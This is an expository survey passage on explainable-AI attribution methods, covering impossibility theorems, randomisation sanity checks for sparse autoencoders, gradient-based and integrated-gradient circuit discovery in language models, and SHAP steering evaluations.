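*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises IG, SHAP, LRP and the plain gradient for giving nonzero scores to *suppressor* variables, which a model uses even though they have no statistical relation to the target. An example is noise $x_2$ that a model subtracts from a noisy signal $x_1$. For a linear model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must give $x_2$ a nonzero score whenever it differs from its baseline, because the model uses it.

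### Other impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues compare their theorem with several narrower ones. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that a complete method can't depend only on the weights within each linear piece of a network, the way the plain gradient does. Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that methods whose scores vary continuously with the input can mislead users about how to change the input near a decision boundary, where the right direction switches. In the same year, Han and colleagues proved that methods based on altered inputs always fail to match the model in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem goes further because the failure can occur at any input, and in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

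*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a similar-sounding theorem about retraining. When features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning free of ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom. The paper also wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but IG and SHAP satisfy both.

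The 2026 paper gives a short argument, verified in the proof language Lean. If income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and another a model that relies mainly on debt ratio. A single feature ranking therefore cannot be faithful to both models. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed this kind of instability between training runs. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced the rate of ranking reversals below 1%, but the averaged rankings report interchangeable features as tied.

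Bilodeau and colleagues examine what a single model's scores show about its behaviour. Caraker and colleagues accept that each model's scores may be correct, and ask whether the ranking would stay the same if the model were retrained. An average over many models is useful to a researcher who wants to know which variables generally matter for a prediction problem. It is less suitable for a lender who must explain a refusal, because one model made the decision and the average includes 24 others that played no part in it.

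## Randomised controls and integrated gradients inside language models, 2024 to 2026

Before researchers can explain what happens inside a language model, they have to decide what its parts are, whereas pixels and table columns are already defined. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to identify the parts.

At each layer, a language model represents every word as a long list of numbers called *activations*, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network with an encoder that picks a few directions from a very large collection and a decoder that adds them up to rebuild the list as closely as possible. Researchers train it on activations from a large body of text and hope that each direction, called a *feature*, stands for one concept, such as legal terminology.

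An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature, then test whether a model can use the description to predict where else the feature is active. A high *interpretability score* means the predictions are accurate.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the 2018 randomisation tests to this score. They trained autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. In some copies they replaced every weight matrix, sometimes excepting the *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent the input words), with noise of the same mean and variance.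 Other copies had the models' weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, which left nothing consistent to describe.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models the trained networks did better, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer models.

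Autoencoders probably score well on random networks for a reason similar to the one that explains edges in saliency maps. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to a single word, and such features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. They accept that the features may correctly describe the simple computation of a random network, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

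### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known random directions. Some directions occurred far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that make up the data.

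Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so the team built three restricted autoencoders for comparison. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 as chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

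| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current measures are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

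"Match" overstates how well the baselines did, because the comparison in the paper's summary uses whichever baseline did best on each measure. That is often the soft-frozen baseline, which is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting point, so the baseline can still learn a good deal from training. In statistical tests across several layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a probing score of 0.72 is unimpressive when fixed random directions reach 0.69.

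Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in the benchmark *MIB*, also found that autoencoder features did no better than the control, which was the individual numbers in the model's ordinary activations. They used both to look for the places where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested each candidate by replacing its value with the value from another question and checking whether the model's answer changed as predicted.

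The attribution axioms could not have revealed this problem, because they apply only after someone has chosen the features. Integrated gradients (IG) would divide a model's output among fixed random directions as completely and consistently as among trained ones.

### Why beating a random network is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends routine tests against a network of the same design with random weights, which is the equivalent of the dead salmon.

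The procedure works for any explanation whose quality can be expressed as a number $T$, such as the accuracy of its predictions. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks, obtains the values $T_1, \ldots, T_B$, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}.$$

A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely yield an explanation this good. Twenty of them are enough for a value below 0.05.

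In one demonstration, researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the embeddings and survives random layers. Comparing with random copies separates what the trained layers add from what the input already contained.

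The paper nevertheless calls correcting such errors "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Its example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ that both copy $X$, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation can keep only $A$, only $B$, or both, and still predict the output perfectly. A preference for small explanations eliminates the explanation with both units, although it is the correct one, and can't decide between the other two. Finding the correct explanation requires intervening on the units. If $X$ is 0 and a researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only $B$ fails to predict.

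In larger networks, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between candidate explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that these explanations depend on the researcher's choices as well as on the model, and that few studies report how much they vary.

The axioms can help with the same two units, whose output equals $A + B - AB$. At $A = B = 1$, switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, and both derivatives are zero, so single interventions and the plain gradient both give each unit zero attribution. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each derivative falls from 1 to 0, and IG gives each unit one half.

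### Scoring the connections in a language model

To learn how a model performs a task, researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The standard method is *activation patching*. For example, a model given "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". The researcher replaces the signal on one connection with its value for "The key on the cabinet" and measures how far the preference for "are" over "is" falls. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections, and testing each one takes a separate run.

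*Edge attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once from the plain gradient. If a connection leads from component $u$ to component $v$, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ for the original and the altered sentence, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$, computed on the original sentence. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, pointed out that this is essentially gradient times input with the altered sentence as the baseline. It therefore inherits the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had described in 2017, and gives no credit where the loss is flat.

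Gradient scores fail completely with one common loss, the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones. Without a patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average, as in IG, over blends of the two sentences' embeddings. They called this method EAP-IG and found that five blends were enough. Unlike IG, it doesn't guarantee completeness, because a component's output needn't change in proportion to the blend. Suppose a component computes $h = x^2$, the loss is $h^3$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss rises by 1. At a blend of $\alpha$, the derivative with respect to $h$ is $3h^2 = 3\alpha^4$, which averages 3/5. Multiplying this by the change in $h$, which is 1, gives the component a score of 0.6.

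Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, blended the activations themselves, which avoids this error but takes longer in deeper models. In the example, the derivative becomes $3\alpha^2$ and the average is 1. They used the method to score autoencoder features and found that plain gradients were already accurate in most of the model, but underestimated the effects in the first layer's main processing block and the early layers' shared activations. IG helped considerably in those places.

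They also trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, then removed the high-scoring features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. This is good evidence that some autoencoder features are useful, whatever their average scores on the standard measures.

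### Integrated gradients against plain gradients

Researchers can check attribution scores more directly in language models than with photographs, because they can carry out the intervention whose effect a score is supposed to predict. Patching also gives each component a value it actually takes for some sentence. This reduces the problem of unnatural inputs, though the combination of values may still be unusual.

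*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the plain gradient's estimates with the real effects. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance, and the gradient overestimated the effect for the connection examined most closely. Researchers had still regarded the method as successful because the circuits it found contained mostly the same components as those found by hand.

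Hanna and colleagues used a stricter test. They kept the circuit, replaced the signals on all other connections with those for the altered sentence, and checked whether the model still behaved as before. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, circuits from EAP-IG matched or outperformed those from plain gradients. On subject-verb agreement, the plain-gradient circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because they left out an essential connection from the embeddings to the first layer. On a task about categories, such as diamonds and gems, the plain-gradient circuit recovered only about half of the behaviour with 2,000 connections, while EAP-IG with the divergence loss recovered all of it. Both methods did worse than real patching on a task that required picking the right name.

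The axiom about flat regions describes this fault exactly, but a randomisation test would not have found it, because the plain gradient depends on the weights and passed such a test in 2018.

The advantage shrank in the larger comparison by Mueller and colleagues. They measured how far each circuit's behaviour differed from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. EAP-IG had the best average, but across the 11 combinations of task and model, it beat the plain gradient four times, lost three times and tied four times. Without one combination, in which EAP-IG scored 0.02 and the plain gradient 0.15, the plain gradient would have been slightly ahead on average. When the team scored whole components instead of connections, IG beat the plain gradient in 10 of 11 comparisons.

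Their results don't favour the version that follows the axioms more closely, either. Blending activations worked best on a small model whose circuit the researchers had built themselves. But it did worst on a set of hard science questions, scoring 0.37 against 0.22 for blending sentences and 0.18 for the plain gradient (lower is better).

Real patching did not always perform best, even though the other methods only approximate it. One reason may be that it tests each connection separately, so it misses pairs like $A$ and $B$ that can substitute for each other.

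An altered backward pass can also do well in these tests. *RelP* (2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. The resulting circuits of autoencoder features were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took less computation to find. Success on the chosen behaviour doesn't establish whether the scores would change for a different answer, a test that some versions of relevance propagation had failed on images.

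### Consistency under a change of coordinates

In 2024 a group of interpretability researchers gave another argument for IG in an online forum. A model's inputs have natural axes, such as individual pixels, but its internal activations usually don't, so researchers can describe them in any coordinates they like. The group argued that the method for assigning credit shouldn't depend on which coordinates they choose. If one axis points straight from the baseline to the actual activations, it should get all the credit, because nothing changes along the others.

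Only the straight path guarantees that a linear combination of the inputs gets no credit when its value is the same at both ends. For example, $F = x_1^2x_2$ rises from 0 at $(0,0)$ to 1 at $(1,1)$, and its two inputs can be described by their average and their difference. The difference stays at zero along the straight path, so the average gets the full credit of 1. On a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the difference grows and then returns to zero, and it gets a credit of $-1/6$ while the average gets $7/6$.

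This requirement is stronger than the affine scale invariance that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used, which covers a change of units on each axis but not a rotation. The argument also has gaps. It relies on the 2017 claim that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms, so it needs the same repair. It also assumes that a method keeps the same path when the axes change. The Shapley-Shubik method uses new paths along the new axes, so it would also assign zero to the difference, but it has no single average gradient that works for every choice of axes.

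Rotations also aren't always harmless, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately and so gives the activations next to it natural axes. The group had no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero and the average activation are both plausible, but the average of one layer doesn't generally produce the average of the next, so credit computed layer by layer may not add up. One critic in the discussion denied that an attribution needs to satisfy completeness.

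### Checking the scores by steering

In an October study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SHAP and IG with autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small ReLU network, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. They scored 116 features by their contribution to each classifier's output, averaged over 2,000 reviews. Then they *steered* the language model by increasing one feature at a time, and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

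The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. The size column uses absolute values, and asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier: SHAP, IG and gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear classifier: weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
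| ReLU network: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| ReLU network: IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| ReLU network: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

On the ReLU network, the three attribution methods agreed much more closely, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful. All three compare each feature with the same reference reviews, so they should agree somewhat even if their scores predict nothing.

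The low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP and IG. Their scores explain the classifiers, while steering measures the language model's preference, so even a perfect explanation of a classifier could predict the steering results badly. The researchers chose this mismatch because they wanted to know about the language model.

The averaging causes a more serious problem for the direction results. For the linear classifier, the averaged score of feature $j$ is

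$$w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its average over the 2,000 reviews and $\mu_j$ its average over the 100 reference reviews. Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is sampling error, and its sign is close to a coin toss. Exact Shapley values for the ReLU network would cancel in the same way, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses their signs. Completeness gives a warning here: the averaged scores must add up to the difference between the classifier's average outputs on the two samples, which should be close to zero.

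Scores for individual reviews avoid this cancellation. When the researchers removed features that were active in a review, the direction of the effect had a small positive correlation with that review's SHAP scores, 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the ReLU network. The linear classifier's weights predicted the direction of steering better than any attribution did. This is because steering adds a chosen amount to a feature and so measures sensitivity, and a linear model's weights are its gradient.
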